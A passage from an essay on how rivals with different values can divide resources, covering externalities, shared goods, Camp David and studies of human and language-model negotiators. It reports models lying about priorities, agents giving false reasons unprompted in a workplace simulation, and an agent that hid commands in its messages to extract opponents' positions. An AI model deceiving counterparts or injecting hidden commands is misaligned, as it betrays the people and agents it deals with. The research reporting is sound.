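None of these rules protects a party whose rival can take whatever it wants. In Armstrong's example, the slug and the republic meet at opposite ends of a wormhole that allows only safe trade, so the slug keeps its leaf if they make no deal. One reader doubted that it would keep the leaf for long. If the republic could seize the leaf, it would have nothing to gain from a bargain.

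## What if each party cares what the other does with its share?

The calculations so far assume that neither party cares what the other does with its share. If Mara takes Earth and Jonas takes the distant galaxies, her score depends only on Earth, even if he fills the galaxies with minds that suffer. When one party's holdings affect another party, economists call the effect an externality. Externalities can reduce or eliminate the gains from a division, but they can also make the gains much larger.

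Someone who objects to suffering anywhere still cares about suffering in a distant galaxy. A party that sees wild nature as mass suffering loses whenever a party that reveres nature spreads ecosystems to new planets. Two groups may also want the same site for incompatible purposes. In a reply to a reader of *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo mentions people who would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others who would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it.

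People who would be upset only if they heard about distant suffering are easier to satisfy than people who care whether it happens, because blocking the information helps only the first group. Nardo proposes firewalls that keep information from the outer regions out of the inner ones, partly so that ordinary concerns don't come to seem trivial.

### How much harm can a division survive?

Suppose Earth is worth 1 to Mara and she has no use for the galaxies, but she loses *L* if Jonas uses them as he likes. Her chance of winning a fight for everything is *p*, and fighting costs nothing. If she wins, she gets 1. If she loses, she gets −*L*, because Jonas has the galaxies and she doesn't have Earth. A fight is therefore worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* to her, while a division that gives her Earth and him the galaxies is worth 1 − *L*. She prefers the division only if

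*L* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

If she fights instead of dividing, she has a chance *p* of preventing the harm and a chance 1 − *p* of losing Earth. At even odds, she prefers to divide only if the harm matters less to her than Earth does.

| Mara's chance of winning (*p*) | Harm at which she would rather fight (*L*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

A weak party will accept a much worse division than a strong party will. If Mara has a 20% chance of winning and *L* is 3, the division is worth −2 to her, so she would prefer an empty universe. She still accepts the division because a fight is worth −2.2.

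We can also build the harm into her value measure. In *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) take the value an agent gets from having each item and subtract the value that agent gets if another has it. They prove that these differences alone determine whether one agent would want to swap shares with another. With two parties, the differences also determine how each party ranks every possible division.

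For Mara, the difference is 1 for Earth and *L* for the galaxies, so her weights are 1/(1 + *L*) and *L*/(1 + *L*). Jonas puts all his weight on the galaxies, so the value difference *d* equals Mara's weight on Earth. The earlier formulas then apply, with a score of 0 for total defeat and 1 for total victory. The table shows the best equal scores at even odds.

| Harm (*L*) | Value difference *d* | Fraction of the galaxies that Mara takes and leaves empty | Score for each side |
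|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 48% | 0.52 |

Some division is therefore still better than a fight when *L* is above 1, though giving Jonas all the galaxies is not. But that division is wasteful, because Mara claims galaxies only to keep Jonas out of them.

This method works less well with three or more parties, because Mara may mind Jonas having a galaxy more than she would mind Priya having it. Such preferences also make it harder to divide indivisible items fairly. When agents care only about their own shares, some allocation always exists in which setting aside one item would end any agent's envy of another. Connor and colleagues show that when agents also care about what others receive, one item is still enough for two agents, but the number needed in the worst case grows with the square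 root of the number of agents.

### Why can similar views gain least from each other?

Hostility doesn't by itself change which divisions are efficient. Suppose Mara dislikes what Jonas would do with the forest and the lake in proportion to how much she values each. The difference to her between having a place herself and Jonas having it then grows by the same factor for both places, so her weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the old swap still gives each of them 0.8. Her dislike reduces the gains from dividing when it falls on parts she would otherwise have been glad to give away.

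Agreement about which parts matter can be a greater obstacle to gains from trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, Annie and Bob worship different gods, and each could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, the environmentalist, than with the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences" effect.

Suppose Annie's and Bob's value measures both assign 0.9 to land for temples and cities and 0.1 to forests, while Claudia's does the reverse. Annie and Claudia can divide the land so that each scores 0.9. Annie and Bob value the land identically, so *d* is zero and no division is better for both than an even chance of getting all of it. A hybrid good wouldn't help them either, because both believe that nobody can worship two deities at once.

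The example depends on Annie seeing little value in Bob's worship. If she thought it 90% as good as her own, she would still have nothing to trade with him, but she would lose only a tenth of what she wanted if he won everything. Two views that need the same resources have less to trade, but they also have less to fight about if they largely agree on what counts as a good outcome.

### Can conditions on use restore the bargain?

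Mara could prevent what she objects to without owning the galaxies, by letting Jonas have all of them on condition that he bans cruelty there. Suppose that *L* is 3, the odds are even, and the ban would prevent 90% of the harm but reduce the galaxies' value to Jonas by only 5%. Mara would then get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, compared with −1 from a fight and −2 from a division without conditions. On the scale from total defeat (0) to total victory (1), she would score 0.93 and he 0.95, compared with the 0.57 each could get by dividing the galaxies.

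Jonas will accept the ban, like any other concession, only if it takes a fraction of his value no larger than Mara's chance of winning, *p*. Mara will prefer a division with the ban to a fight, however large *L* is, if the ban prevents at least a fraction *p* of the harm, because a fight would prevent it with probability *p*. At even odds, any ban that prevents more than half the harm and takes less than half of Jonas's value is better for both than a fight. If Mara's chance of winning were 2%, Jonas would refuse a ban that took 5% of his value, but he might accept it in two fifths of the galaxies.

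Most of the compromises Tomasik describes take this form. In one, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and robot welfarists campaign for a law against it. The two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it shows an ethics committee that it clearly needs to. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it and gives up the others, which may cause most of the suffering.

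Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists could agree on how wildlife should exist as well as how much of it to keep. Some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals that stop being conscious of suffering when a predator eats them. Others might accept simulations of Earth's original wildlife that leave out the computations for suffering. Tomasik admits that the robots would probably still suffer a little, and that not everyone would like the idea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for instance, wrote that he was glad to have real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with robots.

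Tomasik also works out a possible compromise for the case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight. He assumes for illustration that if the welfarists get *w*% of what they want, the ecologists can get up to (100 − *w*²/100)%. The Nash solution then gives the welfarists about 34% and the ecologists about 88%, compared with an expected 20% and 80% if they fight.

A party that only wants to prevent suffering may be unusually easy to bargain with, because it has little use for territory. Tomasik compares suffering to pollution, which people can sometimes pay a polluter to avoid. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, could offer others stars and planets that they might otherwise have won, in return for using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't cause suffering. Suppose they have a 10% chance of winning, and a ban on causing suffering would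 prevent 95% of it but take only 2% of everyone else's value. If they give up all their claims in return for the ban, their expected value rises from 10% to 95% of the maximum, and the others' rises from 90% to 98%.

Conditions on how a party uses its share fail when the harm they would prevent is what that party wants. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting the painful killings by which animals live. To someone who wants real predation on as many planets as possible, a ban that prevents 90% of the suffering might also remove 90% of the value, so no such ban can help both sides. The two sides could still divide the planets if they valued them differently, as they might if one was attached to Earth's own wildlife and the other cared about the total number of suffering animals.

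A bargain is even harder to reach when the dispute is over a single sacred site. Tomasik notes that offers of money seem to make people less willing to compromise on sacred values, so paying one side to give up the site may backfire. People seem more willing to give up one sacred value for another, so a bargain may need to include several holy places or commitments.

Mara would also have to check that Jonas was keeping the ban. In an ordinary division, each side only has to guard its own territory, but a ban on cruelty requires one side to monitor what happens in the other's. Tomasik asks what would stop the owners of a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors. He thinks it might work better to settle every galaxy with a balance of factions, so that each could restrain the others. The factions could also agree, before the first probes left, on a single compromise payload that every probe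 would carry, so that nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. But he doubts that rapidly changing digital minds could preserve their goals for billions of years. Factions that live side by side also lose the protection that distance would give them.

### When everyone benefits from the same outcome

So far Jonas's share has only harmed Mara, but she might also value what he does with it. In *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang prove that if nobody is harmed by another's share, two people can always divide a cake with at most one cut so that neither wants to swap and each gets at least half of the most that any division could give them. The guarantee of at least half can fail when one person's share harms the other. If *L* is 3, Mara's best possible outcome is worth 1 to her, and she gets at least half of that only if Jonas gets no more than a sixth of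 the galaxies.

Much larger gains are possible when many people value the same outcome, whoever provides the resources for it. Forethought calls such an outcome a moral public good if people want it for moral reasons and not for their own benefit. Examples include relieving distant poverty and ending factory farming.

The million people in Forethought's example each own a distant galaxy. Their private projects are simulations of themselves, which hardly matter to anyone else. The common good is something like happy civilisations, which Forethought calls "consensium". The owners value both linearly.

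Each owner values a galaxy of consensium at 1 unit and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. If all one million owners switch their one galaxy to consensium, each gets a million units, but an owner who switches alone gives up 1,000 units to gain 1. Even if everyone else has switched, an owner who goes back to simulations gets 999,999 + 1,000 units instead of a million. Each owner therefore does better by keeping their simulations whatever the others do, so without an agreement nobody makes any consensium.

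Forethought points out that Milton Friedman described the same problem in 1962. He wrote that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but might not give as much without that assurance.

The switch is worthwhile here only if more than a thousand owners take part. Two equally rich parties would gain from funding a shared good together only if each valued it more than half as much as its private projects.

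A second example from Forethought has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People can buy basic goods, simulations of themselves, or consensium. Only basic goods have diminishing returns. People value a dollar's worth of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
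| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act alone, they each spend $400 on basic goods, after which simulations become the better purchase. When they act together, every dollar that one person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from everyone else. This makes consensium twice as good a purchase as simulations, so people stop buying simulations and cut their spending on basic goods to $100 each.

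Forethought says that this kind of trade works especially well when values are linear, whereas it expects little from hybrid goods in that case. People with linear values will spend all their spare money on whatever gives the most value per dollar, so a large enough discount redirects all of that money. Forethought considers linear values plausible for very rich people and gives two theoretical arguments for linearity. The first is that, under some standard assumptions about population ethics, the value of helping people here is independent of how many people live elsewhere only if value is linear in population size. The second is that if a person can affect only a tiny part of all the good in the universe, even a value function with diminishing returns is almost linear over that part.

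Forethought is still very uncertain about what people will want. People today rarely give a much larger fraction of their income to charity when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. If people always spend a fixed fraction on shared goods, a discount doesn't change how much they spend. With diminishing returns, spreading wealth among people who can't coordinate may reduce spending on shared goods, because each has private wants to satisfy first.

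Coordination is the weak point even when values are linear. The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but then a single refusal would block it. If 90% were enough, many would hope that others would sign instead. Advanced technology might even let owners change their own values so that they no longer cared about consensium and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore currently prefers a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods, though this isn't an option for rivals with no government above them.

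A good that one group shares can also harm another group. Forethought's examples include people who work together to punish wrongdoers excessively. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. A group may also prefer a narrower good to a universal one. Nationalists who valued their nation's benefit 100 times as much as consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

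### Giving the other side something to threaten

If Mara cares what happens in the galaxies, Jonas can threaten to do things there that he would not otherwise have done. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Her threat differs from the case of paying the robotics company to change its algorithm, because the company already had its own reason to use that algorithm. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never existed.

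A similar problem arises in auctions. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study sales in which the harm to a losing buyer depends on who wins. They find that the seller can extract payment even from buyers who get nothing. If the harms are large enough, the seller does best to collect payments and keep the item.

Mara could protect herself by hiding what she objects to, but then she couldn't ask Jonas for a ban on it.

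## Do negotiators find these trades when they exist?

People with different priorities usually find some of the available gains and miss the rest. The performance of recent language models ranges from little better than chance to almost perfect, depending on the task, the model and what each side knows about the other. The Princeton students who traded early rounds for later ones had only two outcomes to coordinate on, but most negotiations have many possible packages, and neither side can see what the other values.

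### Laboratory negotiations over several issues

Researchers usually study this by giving each of two negotiators a private table that sets how many points each possible outcome is worth to them. Because the researchers know both tables, they can compare the deal the negotiators reach with the best deals available.

A small example comes from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes a way to train language models to negotiate. Suppose Mara and Jonas have to divide three books, a hat and two balls. Mara values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. Jonas values the hat at 6 points, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Everything together is worth 10 points to either of them, so an even chance of getting it all is worth 5. If Mara takes the books, Jonas takes the hat and each takes a ball, both get 8. Each side concedes what it values less in return for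 what it values more, which negotiation researchers call logrolling.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) describes two mistakes that stop people from finding such deals. The fixed-sum error is to assume that the other side has the same priorities and wants the opposite result on every issue. Mara would make this error if she assumed that Jonas also wanted the books most. The incompatibility error is to miss an issue on which both sides want the same thing. For example, a recruiter and a job candidate might both prefer a June start, but if each thinks the other wants September, they may settle on July as a compromise.

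Many negotiators made the second mistake and settled for worse deals than they could have had. Those who made one mistake were not especially likely to make the other. Thompson and Hastie also found that people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned about them late.

Most people seem to start with the fixed-sum assumption. Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found strong evidence of it in people's numerical estimates, rating-scale answers and comments while thinking aloud. Many corrected the assumption as they negotiated and then discovered joint gains, while those who kept underestimating the possible gains did less well. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people also often failed to benefit from interests they shared.

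Even trained negotiators miss some of the available gains. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of MBA students at the end of a negotiation course negotiated a job offer, covering issues such as salary, bonus, start date and location. On average, the pairs achieved 87% of the largest joint gain they could have made over walking away.

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that negotiators who cared about the other side's result reached better joint outcomes than selfish ones, but not if they gave in easily. A likely reason is that people who give in easily also give up things that matter more to them than to the other side. For example, if Mara gave Jonas a book to please him, she would lose 2 points and he would gain nothing.

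Better information also helps negotiators find these trades. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, and that teams exchanged more information and judged the other side's interests more accurately. Teams of friends did worse than teams of people who were not friends.

Sides that distrust each other can also make offers that cover several issues at once, as Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) propose in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*. If Jonas offers Mara the books and one ball, she can compare that package with the alternatives without having to believe anything he has told her about his priorities.

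### Did Egypt and Israel trade sovereignty for security?

The Sinai settlement is the best-known such trade between states. Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in the 1967 war. In September 1978 President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Begin of Israel negotiated for 13 days at Camp David, with US President Carter as mediator, and a peace treaty followed in March 1979. Israel gave back all of Sinai, and Egypt recognised Israel and accepted limits on its forces there. On the usual account, Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so Egypt could own the land as long as its tanks stayed far from the border. The limit on tanks is a condition on use, like the ban on cruelty that would let Jonas keep the galaxies.

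Much of what historians say about the two leaders fits this account. Rubinowicz and Steinberg (2023) write that Begin made peace with Egypt his top priority from his first day in office. He understood that Sadat wanted to recover Sinai and Egyptian pride without risking another war. Commentary's *Who Won at Camp David?* also describes Sinai, including its oil, as Sadat's main objective. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000), Sinai was not sacred to Begin, and Yamit, the town Israel had to uproot, had only a few thousand residents.

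The concession was still painful. In The Cairo Review's *The Players of Camp David*, a member of the Israeli delegation recalls that many of his colleagues had deep doubts about evacuating the Sinai villages. Both sides also had a use for the oil, so neither could easily give it up.

Egypt's stated priorities were much broader than Sinai. According to *Explaining the Camp David Summit*, Sadat's formal proposal called for full withdrawal from Sinai, the West Bank and Gaza, and for a five-year transition to Palestinian self-determination. Sadat said he wanted a comprehensive peace, not a separate one with Israel. But he also gave Carter a private handwritten paper setting out concessions he was prepared to make. Mahmood reports in *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised* that one of Sadat's advisers, Hasan al-Tuhamy, said he had told the Americans that Israel must leave all the territories it occupied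 in 1967.

How much Egypt gave up therefore depends on what Sadat really wanted. Commentary claims that he did not care much about the Palestinians and mainly wanted to set a precedent for them and avoid Arab criticism. If so, he gave up little that he valued. If his formal proposal reflected his true priorities, he made a large concession to get Sinai back.

Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, argue that the adjusted winner procedure, in which each side spreads 100 points over the disputed issues, could have produced a settlement in this case. But Begin and Sadat never assigned points, so anyone who applies the procedure in hindsight has to estimate them, with the same uncertainty about Sadat's aims.

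The two countries also had a great deal of outside help. A chapter published by Brookings (2016) concludes that they would probably not have reached agreement alone, and that American commitments to each side could change the benefits and risks of a deal. The United States gave both countries billions of dollars in aid and promised to supply Israel with oil if it could not buy enough elsewhere. Such payments add to the resources being divided, so they can make a deal attractive even to sides with identical priorities. American guarantees also made it safer for Israel to hand over land that Egypt might later have used for an attack. Israel reduced this risk further by withdrawing in stages over three years.

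The settlement is good evidence that rivals can trade things they value differently, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a rich and powerful mediator.

### Why did the West Bank resist the same solution?

The two leaders could agree on Sinai partly because they left the hardest question, the West Bank, for later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute contrasts Sinai with the West Bank, which many Israelis regard as part of the historic Land of Israel and where more than 150,000 Israelis lived by 2000. A second Camp David summit that year, between Israeli and Palestinian leaders, ended without an agreement.

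Israeli leaders stressed security and Palestinian leaders stressed statehood, which suggests the same exchange of sovereignty for limits on armed forces. But many people on both sides also wanted the land itself, and in Jerusalem they wanted the same holy places. Two parties can name different top priorities and still have a small value difference *d*, because *d* depends on the weight they give to everything in dispute.

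Sometimes no trade is acceptable to both sides. Zhu and colleagues include a negotiation in which the buyer insists on complete freedom to use a site, but the seller will sell only if its current use continues. The two could agree on a price, but no price would compensate either of them for giving way on use. The right response is to walk away, and they used this case to screen out language models that made a deal anyway.

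### How well do language models negotiate?

Several recent experiments replace the two human negotiators with language models. The researchers assign the models' priorities rather than testing what the models might prefer by themselves.

Some models did better than the MBA students in the same job negotiation, and others did worse. The table shows the average share of the largest possible joint gain that each model achieved when it played both sides, counting only negotiations that ended in a valid deal. The last column shows results with a planning aid, which added steps for tracking what the other side seemed to want and planning each round.

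| Negotiators | Without planning aid | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| MBA students | 87% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

With the planning aid, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. In a similar job negotiation between students and GPT-5 with the planning aid, the students got 54% of the joint gain and GPT-5 got 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

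*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from 160 negotiations between models from two unnamed families. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible results each, so the models could choose from 3,125 packages. The models reached agreement 96% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were efficient. On one issue both sides wanted the same result, yet 77% of the deals missed it.

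A deal counts as inefficient if even a tiny improvement is possible. The deals still captured about 80% of the available joint value. But a package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have captured 76%, so the models' conversations added very little.

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to models' tendency to assume that others share their priorities, much like the fixed-sum error in people. They showed a model the same transcript twice and changed only the model's own table of points. The model identified a negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's, compared with 52% when they did not.

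### Does it help to know what the other side wants?

Knowing the other side's priorities helps a negotiator only if they use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed models usually identified these priorities correctly in their written reasoning.

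The information did little to help the side that had it. When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller used the list to please the buyer and did not ask for enough in return. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

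Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides, before every offer, to name something they would give and something they wanted in return. This brought informed negotiators no closer to an efficient deal, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

Newer models are often better at using information about the other side's values, but they sometimes use it to take a larger share in ways that reduce the joint gain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 90 small markets where each side had plenty of one resource and preferred the other. The table shows how much of the maximum joint gain four of the models achieved, depending on what each side knew about the other's values.

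| Model on both sides | Knew only the other's ranking | Knew the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |

In a market of the kind they used, knowing the other side's exact values can reduce the total gain. Suppose Mara has three units of timber and one of fish, and Jonas has one of timber and three of fish. She values timber at 10 a unit and fish at 90, while he values timber at 60 and fish at 40. If they exchange three units of timber for three of fish, she gains 240 and he gains 60. But if Jonas knows how much she values fish, he can offer one unit of fish for all three units of her timber. He then gains 140 and she gains 60. She is still better off than without a deal, but the total gain falls from 300 to 200.

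GPT-6 Sol often made counteroffers like this. In markets where the second side had the better opportunity, exact information raised that side's gain by 11% of the maximum total and lowered the first side's by 22%.

Knowing each other's exact values helped negotiators more when there were more possible trades. With ten resources instead of two, it improved the results of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's result, for example, rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum. Dividing stars, planets, places and centuries would be more like the ten-resource case, so negotiators might need detailed knowledge of each other's values to find most of the gains.

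In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers supply-chain contracts, the models together fell 4.6 percentage points short of full efficiency. The flagship models fell 1.1 points short and never failed to reach a deal. Differences between models may also matter when each side is represented by its own model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models haggled over real goods on people's behalf, and people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than people represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

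### How much do instructions matter?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of instructions, a competition run by MIT researchers. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In one scenario, they negotiated only the price of a chair. Two others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a candidate, allowed trades across issues.

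Agents instructed to be warm created more joint value and earned more points in the negotiations over several issues, mainly because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal, they got fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got more points from the deals they made, but created less joint value.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, a trick that would not work on people. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The best all-round agent had instructions to analyse both sides' priorities before it started. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and did better than 99% of agents at creating value and better than 93% at claiming it.

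### Why does it pay to misstate priorities?

A negotiator who pretends to want what the other side wants can demand something in return for giving it up. Suppose Mara has no use for the hat but tells Jonas that it matters as much to her as to him. She then "gives up" the hat in return for both balls. She gets the books and the balls, worth 10 points to her, and he gets only the hat, worth 6 to him. Jonas accepts because 6 is more than the 5 he could expect from a 50% chance of getting everything. The fixed-sum assumption probably helps Mara, because people who already expect others to share their priorities are easy to convince.

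Jonas can do the same by pretending to want the books. If both bluff, each demands both balls in exchange for something they don't value, and the talks fail. The table lists Mara's points first and Jonas's second.

| | Jonas is honest | Jonas bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Mara is honest | 8, 8 | 6, 10 |
| Mara bluffs | 10, 6 | 5, 5 |

A negotiator does better by bluffing against an honest opponent and by being honest against a bluffer. If neither can predict the other's choice, the only stable pattern in which both behave alike is for each to bluff two thirds of the time. They then fail to reach agreement in 44% of negotiations, and each averages 6.7 points instead of 8.

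A worse fallback makes bluffing less attractive. If a failed negotiation left each negotiator with 2 points instead of 5, each would bluff only a third of the time, and they would fail to agree in 11% of cases. Each would average 7.3 points.

Language models can bluff in this way. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a shared river. One cares most about irrigation and the other about hydropower. The first, which has instructions to deceive, leads the second to believe that it too cares most about hydropower, and ends up with the higher score. Sadat's opening demand for the West Bank may have worked similarly, if *Commentary* is right that the territory mattered little to him.

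Some models lie much more often than others. In negotiations between different models, Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok 4, as judged by another language model. These figures cover all kinds of lies, including lies about costs and outside offers. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint gain, about 2 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. Lies were often more common in bargaining over a single price than over several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of 50% when bargaining over a single price and 23% over several issues.

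Models may also mislead without being told to. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace in which AI agents assign tasks for their users. Two of the users have privately refused to work with a colleague who harassed them, but one of them has to. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their user from working with him, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. These agents, which ran on open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, had instructions to keep private matters private, but none to deceive. The share that revealed the true reason fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 1% with a strong one.

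Most of these negotiations ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave way. Honesty alone would not have solved this, since both wanted the same task. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that models lost 21.6% of the joint value when allowed to misrepresent their priorities and 19.5% when told to be honest, a difference that could be due to chance. The models missed so many good trades even when told to be honest that deception could add little to the loss.

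Liars may be punished later if they are found out. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2000) studied repeated games in which one person proposes a split of money and another accepts or rejects it. People rejected offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from people who had told the truth or whose lies had stayed hidden. But exposure had little effect on how the liars behaved afterwards. Lies about priorities are also harder to expose than lies about facts, because only the liar knows what they really want.

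Negotiators can use their exact values without revealing them to an opponent by telling only a mediator, as Sadat did with his private paper for Carter. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with a third copy of the same model, which proposed trades that both sides could accept or reject. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, the results were close to the maximum. But the researchers had supplied the true values, so neither side could mislead the mediator as Jonas did by misreporting how he valued the forest and the lake.

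## Do real agents differ in these ways, and would the differences last?

People differ widely in patience. Language models also differ from people and from one another, although many of their answers change with the wording of the question. Most of the evidence comes from choices about modest sums of money over months or years, from which we can infer little about how anyone would value distant galaxies. Reflection, wealth or competition could also remove the differences before agents are able to divide galaxies between them.

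### How much do people differ in patience?

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which have about 90% of the world's population. Each person made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The later payment was raised if the person had just chosen the money today and lowered if they had chosen to wait. This narrowed down the later payment that the person would value the same as the payment today. The survey also asked people how willing they were to give up something now to benefit more later.

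The researchers combined the answers into one patience score. The United States, Canada and Australia together scored 0.73 standard deviations above the world average, and South America scored 0.21 below it. But differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation. The spread among people in the same country was therefore about two and a half times the spread of the country averages. Two governments that represent everyone in their countries may have less to gain from trading across time than two groups that people join because of how patient they are.

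*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) combined this survey with other data sets. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research blog's summary of their work, the combined data cover 116 countries, and different surveys rank countries in much the same order. Populations whose common ancestors lived longer ago also differ more in patience, which suggests that cultures pass patience on.

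The differences between countries may be shrinking. Kotschy and Sunde (2023) found that people born more recently have more similar preferences across countries. But even if every country's average became the same and nothing else changed, more than 86% of the variation that Falk and his colleagues measured would remain.

A single score can also miss how someone's choices depend on the stakes and their circumstances. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found similar inconsistencies across countries. People often discount large sums less than small ones. For example, someone may prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. If this pattern continued for much larger stakes, people would be more patient about galaxies than their answers about money suggest. Choices also varied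 with inequality and people's financial circumstances. Someone who takes the money today may need it for rent, and may care about next year as much as anyone else.

### How do language models choose between sooner and later?

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' discount rates were between an eighth and a third of people's. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference may not mean that models in general have become more patient.

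In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 immediately and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers worked out which later sum a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward after a delay *t* is worth 1/(1 + *ht*) times as much as an immediate one, where *h* measures impatience. Larger models' answers fitted this kind of curve better than smaller models' answers did. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

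The shape of the curve could matter more than the difference in rates. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put people's *h* at about 0.013 per day, so a reward loses half its value in about 11 weeks. Suppose a person and a model with a third to an eighth of that rate divide a hot spring that flows for a billion years. If both discounted at constant rates, each could score between 0.68 and 0.81, depending on the ratio of their rates. If both followed hyperbolic curves, the value difference *d* would be only 0.04 to 0.08, and they couldn't both gain more than 8%. Both would want mainly the late heat, because each would place more than 60% of the total value after the first thousand years.

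We can't infer how people would value a delay of a billion years from their answers about delays of a few years. Still, the calculation shows that a large measured difference in patience doesn't guarantee a large gain from trade. Hyperbolic discounters may also find it harder to keep a bargain, because they always value the next few years especially highly.

Many models don't choose consistently enough to have a discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a sum of money today and a larger sum later, with amounts up to about $85. A consistent chooser would wait more often if the extra payment were larger or the delay shorter, but most models' choices did not follow this pattern.

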